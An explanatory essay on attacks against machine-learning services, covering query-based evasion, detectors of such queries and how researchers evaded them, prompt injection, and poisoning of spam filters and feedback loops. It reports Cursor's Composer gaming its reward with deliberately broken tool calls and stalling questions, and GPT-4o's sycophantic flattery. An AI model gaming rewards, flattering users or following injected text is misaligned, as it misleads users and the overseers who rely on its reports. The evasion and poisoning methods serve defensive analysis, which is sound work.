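All of these attacks were on images, where an attacker can make slight changes to thousands of pixel values. An attacker can't change words that way, so the query counts don't carry over directly to email. Malware classifiers are a closer match, because the attacker has to change a program without breaking it. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that when classifiers had no way to detect an attack in progress, a query attack evaded them more than 70% of the time on average, and every time in some cases.

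Large general-purpose models have resisted at least one older query attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that the attack, using 241 queries per image, succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-5, 1% on Gemini and never on Claude. But one old method's failure is weak evidence that these models are robust, and testing them is cheap. The paper's own method uses 121 queries per image, which cost 15 to 21 cents on the three models. Another version sends all its queries to a model on the attacker's own computer, so there are no API fees.

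### Coarser answers, slower service and tougher models

Operators can make attacks harder by returning less information. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, hiding everything except the label multiplied the median number of queries by more than 230, to 2.7 million. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that the image-recognition company Clarifai then charged, that would have cost about $6,500 for one image. Hiding scores is still worthwhile, since few honest customers need them to four decimal places, but it doesn't stop an attack that uses only labels. The operator can't hide the label without giving up the service. A spammer can also learn the label without the endpoint, by emailing his own account and checking which folder the message lands in.

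Rate limits now give much less protection, for the same reason. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries but is limited to one a minute would take about 167 hours, long enough for someone to notice. The contract for the mail endpoint allowed 60 requests a minute per account. At that rate, 2.7 million queries would take a month, 11,550 would take a little over three hours, and 21 would take less than half a minute. OWASP still says that fooling an unfamiliar model usually takes thousands of queries, but the 2026 results show attacks succeeding with fewer, at least for image labelling. OWASP also lists zero queries for a transfer attack, which is built entirely on a similar model.

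Adversarial training changes the model instead of the interface. The operator generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier. When they trained it with changes of ε = 0.15, examples built on a substitute model still fooled it 38.54% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 71.25% at ε = 0.4. Training with ε = 0.3 reduced those rates to 1.31% and 10.30%.

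Stronger attacks have since reduced the benefit of adversarial training without removing it. Limited to 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' method fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on 50.5% of images, compared with more than 95% for an ordinary ImageNet model. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories, it fooled an adversarially trained model on 22.5%.

Adversarial training is the only one of the three replies that makes the model itself harder to fool, but the operator has to anticipate the kind of change an attacker will make. Researchers can train a model against slightly altered pixels because they can define "slightly". Nobody has defined an equivalent limit for a spammer, who can rewrite the whole message or hide half of it.

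### Looking for a run of similar requests

Many query attacks send lots of nearly identical inputs, which honest customers seldom do. An operator who compares each request with earlier ones might therefore detect an attack before it succeeds, even if no single request looks suspicious.

Chen and colleagues built a detector on this idea. A small neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. For each new request, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier requests from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. The operator can close any account the detector flags, so the attacker's cost depends on how many accounts he has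 to open.

Unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and another triggered 6,377. The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by rotating, brightening or otherwise disguising each query, but the attack either failed or still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

An attacker with many cheap accounts could tolerate that. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that instead compares requests across all accounts. It rounds each image's pixel values, computes short codes from many segments of the image and keeps some of these codes as a fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with any earlier one, the system rejects the request. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and when it rejected every request it flagged, attack success fell to 0%.

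Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke both detectors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. They noticed that an attacker could learn something from each rejection about how similar queries could be before the detector rejected them. Their method first sends copies of an input with different amounts of noise and uses the rejections to find the smallest amount that gets through. It then runs an ordinary attack with queries spaced at about that distance, replacing any rejected query with another chosen at random.

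Against Blacklight on ImageNet, one attack went from never succeeding to succeeding every time, with an average of 10,551 queries. Some other attacks succeeded only about 40 or 50% of the time, but an attacker needs only one that works. The extra queries cost from under a dollar to about $18 at commercial prices. Evading Chen and colleagues' detector took even less ingenuity, because newer attacks used so few queries that spreading them over 2 to 21 accounts gave success rates of 98% or more.

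When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, wrongly flagged images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how much such detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

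Defenders have kept improving their methods. In tests by MalProtect's designers, their query attack evaded most earlier detectors at least 60% of the time and MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new request to earlier ones in a graph and reports better results than previous detectors, including against Feng and colleagues' method.

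The attacks have improved too. Liu and colleagues' attack originally triggered the Blacklight detector in more than three quarters of attempts. After they added random noise to each query, Blacklight detected none of the attempts, and 43% succeeded within 100 queries. That is well below their success rate against undefended services, so the detector still made the attack less effective.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found another way past Blacklight and then proposed a detector with two stages. The first looks for similar requests using random choices that the attacker can't see. The second looks at how the model's scores change over time, which helps separate attacks from harmless requests that are also similar, such as frames from a security camera. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer,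 and this leaves a pattern in the scores. In their tests, the detector caught up to 100% of the attacks, including Feng and colleagues', with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, which is high if the penalty is a closed account.

Very short attacks are the hardest for any of these systems to detect. Chen and colleagues' detector can't report anything until an account has sent 50 requests, and a typical attack on Google's service in 2026 would have finished by then. If the attacker does all his searching on a substitute model, the only request left to detect is the finished adversarial example.

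The approach also suits some services better than others. Blacklight focuses on images and leaves text to future work. Mail would be difficult because a legitimate newsletter produces thousands of almost identical messages. The mail company could not treat similarity alone as suspicious, but it could use it to decide which accounts to examine more closely.

### When instructions and data share a channel

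Language models raise a further problem because they lack the separation between instructions and data that conventional software can enforce. A program can send a database a fixed command with a blank in it and supply a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens that includes the operator's instructions, the user's request and any document the user wants it to read. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's part priority, but that priority is a learned tendency, and the way the model processes text does not enforce it.

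Suppose the mail company replaces its classifier with a language model and tells it to decide whether the following message is spam. The message might contain a sentence about how to classify it. That sentence is valid text, as the contract requires, and the company can't ban such sentences without also blocking honest emails about spam filters. The model's training determines whether it treats the sentence as evidence about the message or as an order.

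Filters that scan prompts for hostile instructions can stop familiar attacks, but a filter that read only the full-size pictures in Trail of Bits' 2025 demonstrations would have found no instructions to block. OWASP says attackers can often reuse ready-made inputs that work on the first attempt, so rate limits and searches for repeated queries don't help much.

Operators can reduce the damage by limiting the actions a model's answer can trigger. A wrongly classified message wastes a few seconds of one recipient's time, whereas an assistant that follows instructions in a message and can also send mail might forward a customer's private correspondence. The confirmation step that Trail of Bits recommends for sensitive actions would also guard against that.

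## The case that retraining on stored requests is the greater danger

A spam message that fools a mail company's filter usually bothers only its recipient. But if the company stores the message as an example of good mail and retrains on it, the mistake becomes part of the filter that every customer uses.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, called attacks on training "potentially more harmful" than attacks that only exploit a model's existing mistakes. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares poisoning with a stored attack on a website, in which someone saves hostile content that the site later processes. The site's owner can delete a hostile comment, but poison in a model's weights is more diffuse and harder to find or remove. Deleting the training record doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

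### A cut-off that moves

Suppose the company's filter gives each message a single score for how suspicious it looks. Legitimate mail averages 2 and spam averages 8. The training program sets the cut-off at the midpoint, 5, and the filter blocks anything above it.

A spammer sends 300 messages that score 6 to accounts he controls. The filter blocks them all, and he presses "not spam" on each one. The company adds them to its 900 examples of legitimate mail, and the average for legitimate mail becomes

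(900 × 2 + 300 × 6) / 1,200 = 3.

The new cut-off is (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. A message scoring 5.4, which the filter would have blocked before, now passes for any sender and any customer. The filter would still block the 300 messages, which score 6, but the spammer needed them only to move the cut-off.

The drift can compound if the company keeps its old examples and adds only new "not spam" reports. Suppose honest customers send hardly any of these reports, and the spammer sends 300 false ones a month, always on messages one point above the current cut-off. Messages further above the cut-off would move the average more but would be easier to spot.

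| Month | Score of the new false reports | Average for "legitimate" mail | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 3.70 | 5.85 |
| 3 | 6.85 | 4.23 | 6.11 |

By the third month, messages scoring 6 get through without any false reports. New legitimate messages slow this down a lot. If the company had also added 900 of them in the second month, the cut-off would have reached only 5.53.

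The filter's own mistakes can add to the drift. Suppose the company labels stored mail with the filter's verdicts. After the first month, spam from other senders that scores between 5 and 5.5 enters the training data as legitimate mail. Adding 100 such messages at 5.4 to the first month's examples raises the cut-off to 5.59, although nobody reported them falsely. The next version then lets in slightly higher-scoring spam, which also enters the training data as legitimate mail.

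This example favors the attacker. He supplied a quarter of the "legitimate" examples in the first month, and a filter that relies on a plain average is unusually easy to manipulate.

### Poison with the correct label

Attackers needed a much smaller share of the messages in a test on a real filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They imagined an organisation that filters everyone's mail with SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on incoming mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose its headers. Every attack email is correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so the attacker needs no false reports, only the addresses of people whose mail the organisation trains on.

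SpamBayes scores each word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate mail:

word score = (share of spam containing it) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

It moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message into a number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

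Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "rehearsal" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Before the adjustment for rare words, its score is 0.2% / (0.2% + 1%), or about 0.17. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, about 2.2%, and its score rises to 0.69. The score of a very common word would hardly change, because the word already appeared in thousands of spam messages. But most emails contain some less common words, and the attacker can put tens of thousands of them in each attack email.

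Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet version did more damage because its list included slang and common misspellings. When attack emails made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, it caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A spammer can benefit if users get fed up and turn the filter off.

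Barreno and colleagues later reported results for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is about ten emails. Before the Usenet attack, SpamBayes recognised 97% of legitimate mail. Afterwards it recognised 47%, labelled 24% as spam and was unsure about the rest. The share of spam it caught rose from about 80% to 99%, so an operator who watched only for missed spam would have thought the filter was improving.

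The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The 10 MB limit in the mail endpoint's contract wouldn't have stopped them, because a 90,000-word list takes up about a megabyte. A limit on distinct words in each training example would help more, but the attacker could spread the list over more emails.

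The second attack needs far fewer words. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and the names of its staff. Once the customer's filter has trained on that spam, the real bid looks suspicious. Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack, and its success depends on how much of the target email the attacker can guess. Barreno and colleagues measured this with attack emails again making up 1% of the training inbox:

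| Words guessed correctly | Target still labelled legitimate | Target labelled unsure | Target labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The 2008 results were milder. When Nelson and colleagues added 100 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox and guessed half the words in the target email, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. The size of the effect depends on the setup. A focused attack may also be harder to notice, because other mail arrives as usual. The researchers' proposed defence, which discards training messages that make the filter less accurate, removed every dictionary email but missed most of the focused ones.

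Both attacks block legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that uses harmless, correctly labeled messages to let spam in. An attacker who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A reviewer would correctly label this message as legitimate. But both messages contain the same words, so if a filter only checks which words are present, training it on the harmless message makes it more likely to accept the spam. The attacker has to make sure the operator retrains before the spam is sent, and the attack works less well if the spam contains words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

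SpamBayes relied entirely on its learned word scores. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning might affect filters such as SpamAssassin less, because they use a similar learner as only one part of a larger system.

### False reports at Gmail

Bursztein reports that spammers have also tried this against a live service, with at least four large malicious attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", as the spammer did in the cut-off example. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports there were and gives no evidence that any attempt worked. Google also tests new classifiers before release, so an attempt could fail even if the false reports reached the training data. Still, professional spammers evidently thought the retraining loop was worth attacking repeatedly.

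Bursztein distinguishes this model skewing from feedback weaponization, in which attackers use reports or ratings to make a system treat good content as abusive. In the cut-off example, such an attack would lower the cut-off. Suppose a rival company reports 300 legitimate newsletters as spam, each scoring 4, and the mail company adds them to 900 spam messages averaging 8. The spam average falls to 7 and the cut-off falls from 5 to 4.5. A legitimate newsletter scoring 4.7 now goes to the spam folder, even if nobody reported it.

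In 2017, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores, hoping to lower its ranking. Bursztein also found a black-market post about how to "use Google" against a competitor. Other attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content to hide their own activity or get those people punished. He therefore advises operators not to assume that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it, and not to let reports trigger penalties directly.

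He classes feedback weaponization as data poisoning, but it can do harm even if no model is trained on the feedback. A flood of one-star ratings lowers an app's average immediately. If the store also trains its ranking model on those ratings, the attack may affect similar apps too. The mail company would have to check reports before it blocks a sender and again before it trains on them.

Newer systems that learn from feedback are vulnerable in the same way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that learns from feedback which flight providers people prefer. A provider would have an obvious reason to cheat. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) and *AI Integrity* (2026) describe how attackers can also poison chatbots through users' ratings.

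### What Tay did and didn't learn

Tay is probably the best-known supposed case of poisoning by users, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and posted other abuse. MITRE, an American research organisation, still lists Tay in its catalogue of attacks on AI as a case of poisoned training data. According to the entry, users skewed Tay's dataset towards racist language, and Tay then repeated it unprompted to innocent people.

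Microsoft presented Tay as a system that learned from conversation. Its website said, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes the Microsoft researcher Kati London making almost the same claim in an interview before the launch. Microsoft also reserved the right to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*.

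So Microsoft could store strangers' messages and had said that Tay would learn from them. But The Mary Sue's *Microsoft’s Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet* reported that the website also described Tay's "primary data source" as anonymised public data that the team had cleaned and filtered. None of this shows that Microsoft updated a shared model with users' messages during those 16 hours.

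Many of the worst tweets have a simpler explanation, which is that Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). 4chan users began discussing Tay at 11 a.m. and spent hours trying to provoke it, with little success. At about 4:50 p.m., someone stumbled on the command, and within five minutes instructions were on 4chan.

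Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim because he couldn't find evidence for it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) reports that a search through tens of thousands of tweets found dictation was almost always the cause. Users had also spread screenshots that cut off the instruction, so the tweets looked spontaneous.

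Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought this was a typical mistake for a program that builds sentences from a large collection of text. The answer may have come from data Microsoft gathered before the launch. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, so he couldn't rule out that Tay had learned from users. But nobody has publicly shown that one user's abuse changed Tay's answers to another user.

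A bot can embarrass its owner without learning anything. Fortune (2016) reports that the media company Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot, built to retweet messages from fans, to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. If Tay mostly repeated what users dictated, it is better evidence of the danger of missing input checks than of retraining. Thomas blamed poor quality control for the repeat command being left in the public version.

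Less famous bots provide clearer evidence. The developer Anthony Garvan made a game called "Bot or Not?", in which a bot reused phrases it had learned from people. After the game became popular on Reddit, he typed "Hi!" and the bot replied with a racist slur. According to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, Garvan went through users' comments and found that a handful of people had worked out how the bot learned and had sent it large numbers of racist messages. He partly fixed the problem by removing slurs.

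Thomas also quotes a developer who traced a chatbot's racism to one abusive user in the logs. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and a few months later it was much less racist but still occasionally produced something offensive. In both cases, one person's messages affected what the bot wrote to someone else. It remains unproven that this happened with Tay.

### Microsoft's advice and Shostack's reply

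Three years after Tay, Microsoft told its security reviewers to assume that attackers had already poisoned their training data and compromised its supplier. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and teams depended on unvetted public datasets.

They rate the severity of targeted poisoning as critical, but they give the same rating to attacks in which a crafted input forces a particular wrong answer. They do consider poisoning more persistent, comparing targeted poisoning to a compromised computer that gives an intruder a lasting foothold on a network, and random misclassification to a temporary denial of service. That persistence makes retraining the greater danger for the mail filter, where one wrong answer does little harm. But a single hostile request could do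 more harm than months of skewed training if the system is an assistant that can send private correspondence to strangers.

Under the guide, reviewers of a system that trains on user-supplied inputs should ask what checks the team runs on those inputs, who can contribute to the data, and how the team would know if someone had tampered with it. They should also ask how they themselves would attack their data sources to harm a competitor. One of the guide's examples is submitting a company's antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to block it.

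Two of the questions about recovery are whether the team can quarantine hostile data and retrain the affected models, and whether it can return to an earlier version. The mail company would need to do both. Restoring last month's filter would immediately return the cut-off from 5.5 to 5, but if the 300 false reports stayed in the training data, the next round of training would raise it to 5.5 again. If the company only deleted the reports, the cut-off would stay at 5.5 until the filter was retrained. The company also has to identify the reports, so the guide's questions include whether a team could trace a problem back to the point where it entered the dataset.

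*FRAME* (2025), a more recent risk questionnaire, asks whether an operator retrains its model from scratch or fine-tunes it, which means training the existing model further. The choice also affects recovery, because training from scratch on cleaned data removes the poison, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that may still contain it.

Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, thought much of Microsoft's guidance restated ordinary practice. Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system before an attacker does, often by drawing how data moves through it. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he suggested that the question about user-supplied inputs amounts to "did you diagram?" A team that drew a proper data-flow diagram, including its training data, would already have the answer. He made the same objection to the advice on trust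 boundaries, the places where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

He found the section on harm to customers "very Tay-focused", because three of its eight questions concerned trolling or bad publicity, and he was surprised by how little it said about bias. He also worried that a long list of review questions would encourage teams to leave security until just before launch. He would rather teams ask early on whether they *will* train on users' inputs, and what they'll do each time they add a new source of data.

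Shostack welcomed Microsoft's work, agreed that the problem was hard, and wrote that testing code for bugs could not secure AI systems on its own. His criticism was mostly about what was new in the problem and when to raise it. The mail company's diagram would have an arrow from the "not spam" button to the training data, and another from that data to the filter that every customer uses. Drawing it early would show the team where to put a check, but they would still have to work out how to tell 300 false reports from honest ones.

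## The case that learning from users is a manageable risk

Operators who train on user data generally know that some users will lie to them, but they train on it anyway because real use is the best evidence of what people need from a model. A mail filter that stopped learning would also get worse, because spammers keep changing their messages. The mail company therefore has to compare the harm from some false reports with the harm from a filter that is months out of date.

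Operators also expect honest users to outnumber the liars. In the cut-off example, 300 false reports moved the cut-off from 5 to 5.5 because the company had only 900 examples of legitimate mail. With 90,000 examples, the same reports would move it to about 5.01. If the company kept its 900 examples but counted at most ten reports per account, a spammer with one account could move the cut-off only to 5.02. He would need 30 accounts to reach 5.5. The company also tests each new filter before release and keeps the old one in case something goes wrong.

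GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, relied on the first of these arguments in March 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on individual users' exchanges with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that tests with data from Microsoft's own employees had already led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. This result supports learning from real use, but it doesn't show that learning from strangers is safe, because Microsoft can identify and discipline its employees.

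### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its model Composer on users' behaviour several times a day. Composer writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earned high rewards.

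Companies mostly train coding models on simulated tasks. They can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but they find it much harder to simulate the programmer. Cursor avoids the problem by learning from real ones, in a repeating cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users react to Composer's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards.
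3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor wants it short because feedback is most useful for training the same version of the model that produced the responses. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. This gives some protection against attackers, because a few false reactions would make up very little of a batch.

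When Cursor compared versions on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. But small improvements may add up for a company that can repeat the process several times a day.

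Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains a simplified version of its rewards. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

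0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. ZenML points out that dropping the weakest suggestions would by itself account for some of that rise.

The same formula shows roughly how honest use dilutes an attack. Suppose honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 20% of the time, so Tab would normally learn to stop showing it. An attacker who wants Tab to keep showing it can accept it himself until p rises above 25%. He needs more than 10,000 false acceptances if honest users see the suggestion 150,000 times between updates, but only 11 if they see it 150 times. A real neural network also learns from similar situations, which could help or hinder him. Still, a large total number of users protects common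 situations much better than rare ones.

### Rewards that the model learned to exploit

Jackson and colleagues openly describe a mistake in how Cursor trained Composer, a model that often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer therefore learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

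Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

This behaviour is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues think it is a bigger risk when a model learns from live users, but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when it doesn't do the work. The researchers treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

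Their account doesn't mention hostile users, and the argument about complaints assumes that users want good code. An attacker with many accounts could accept bad code and complain about good code. Because Cursor trains almost entirely on fresh interactions, these false reactions wouldn't pile up in a dataset as the spammer's reports did. But the next training cycle would start from weights those reactions had helped change, and honest users' reactions would have to reverse the effect. Cursor's tests might catch a general decline in quality, but they could easily miss a change that affected only one rarely used library.

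### What chatbot companies train on

The main chatbot companies also train on users' conversations, and their policies treat personal accounts differently from business customers. The table below covers personal accounts and draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the privacy notice for Google's Gemini, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such policies.

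| Company | Ordinary conversations | Conversations in which the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | Stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google | May train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May use them for training even when the setting is off |

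OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on requests to their APIs by default. But OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs and outputs for training, and Anthropic may train on a business customer's conversation if someone submits feedback on it. GitHub's change also leaves out its business plans.

These defaults block the most direct way for a stranger's API request to enter the training data of a large general model. They exist mainly to reassure customers about privacy, though, and an attacker can still contribute data by opening a personal account or opting in. They also don't protect a company that retrains its own model on its own logs, as the mail company does.

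Ratings give an outsider more control than ordinary conversations do, because the user chooses which conversation to submit. A rating doesn't guarantee that a company will train on the conversation, and the policies don't explain how companies select or check the conversations they use.

Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. This protects privacy but removes part of the record of where the data came from. A company can still limit the number of ratings from each account if it counts them before removing the IDs. If it discovers months later that a group of accounts was malicious, it may have no way to find the ratings they sent.

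### A bad update with no attacker

Ratings can also push a model in a bad direction even when every user rates honestly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

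The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It didn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

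A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores them 0.8 and 0.7, but 60% of users like the candid answer and 80% like the flattering one. The company combines the two as

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × share of users who like it,

where w is the weight it gives to ratings. With w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. Collecting a million more ratings wouldn't help, since they would only measure the 60% and 80% more precisely. Averaging over many people dilutes a few odd ratings, but it preserves any preference that most of them share.

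OpenAI's tests before release also failed to stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the quantitative results. Such user trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal OpenAI had just added to training. A trial that relies on users' approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become sycophantic.

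Recovery was fairly quick. The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This gives some support to the view that the risk is manageable. But anyone talking to the model could notice the flattery, whereas a model with a backdoor would behave normally for almost everyone.

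OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. The safety tests that could already block a release mostly concerned the harm malicious users might do with the model's answers. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss users who might corrupt the ratings.

### What surveys of practitioners found

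How well these safeguards need to work depends partly on how many people try to defeat them. Gmail's spammers did try, but few other operators have published anything similar. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone get around an AI system, but few of their descriptions involved attacks on a model:

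| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Misleading input to a trained model | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the first five are doubtful. Two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents weren't convinced that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

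Another respondent described a model that got worse after one very common family of malware distorted its training. The cause was a badly configured filter, though the problem looked like poisoning.

About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely. The most common reason respondents gave for not worrying about poisoning, in 14 replies, was that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that low concern may be justified, because companies give outsiders little access to their models. This reasoning makes sense for the respondent whose company trained on its own clinical studies, but it doesn't apply to the mail company, which trains on messages that outsiders write.

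Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may underestimate how often attacks happen. They recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and up to a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience. They also did the survey before ChatGPT existed, when far fewer people could talk to a model and rate its answers.

### Simple attacks and thin records

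Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 alone could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the others used tricks that phishers have known for decades.

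Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, so operators should concentrate on the likeliest attacks. They also describe how Facebook's spam detection combines several layers and delays its verdict, so an attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from each attempt. This supports the view that a well-designed system can keep the risk under control even if the model inside it has weaknesses.

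But a spammer doesn't need to compute a gradient to press "not spam." False reporting takes little effort and no technical skill, so if attackers look for the easiest method, an unguarded feedback button should appeal to them. Evidence that attackers avoid elaborate methods therefore does little to reassure an operator who trains on user reports. Apruzzese and colleagues also write of their main claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

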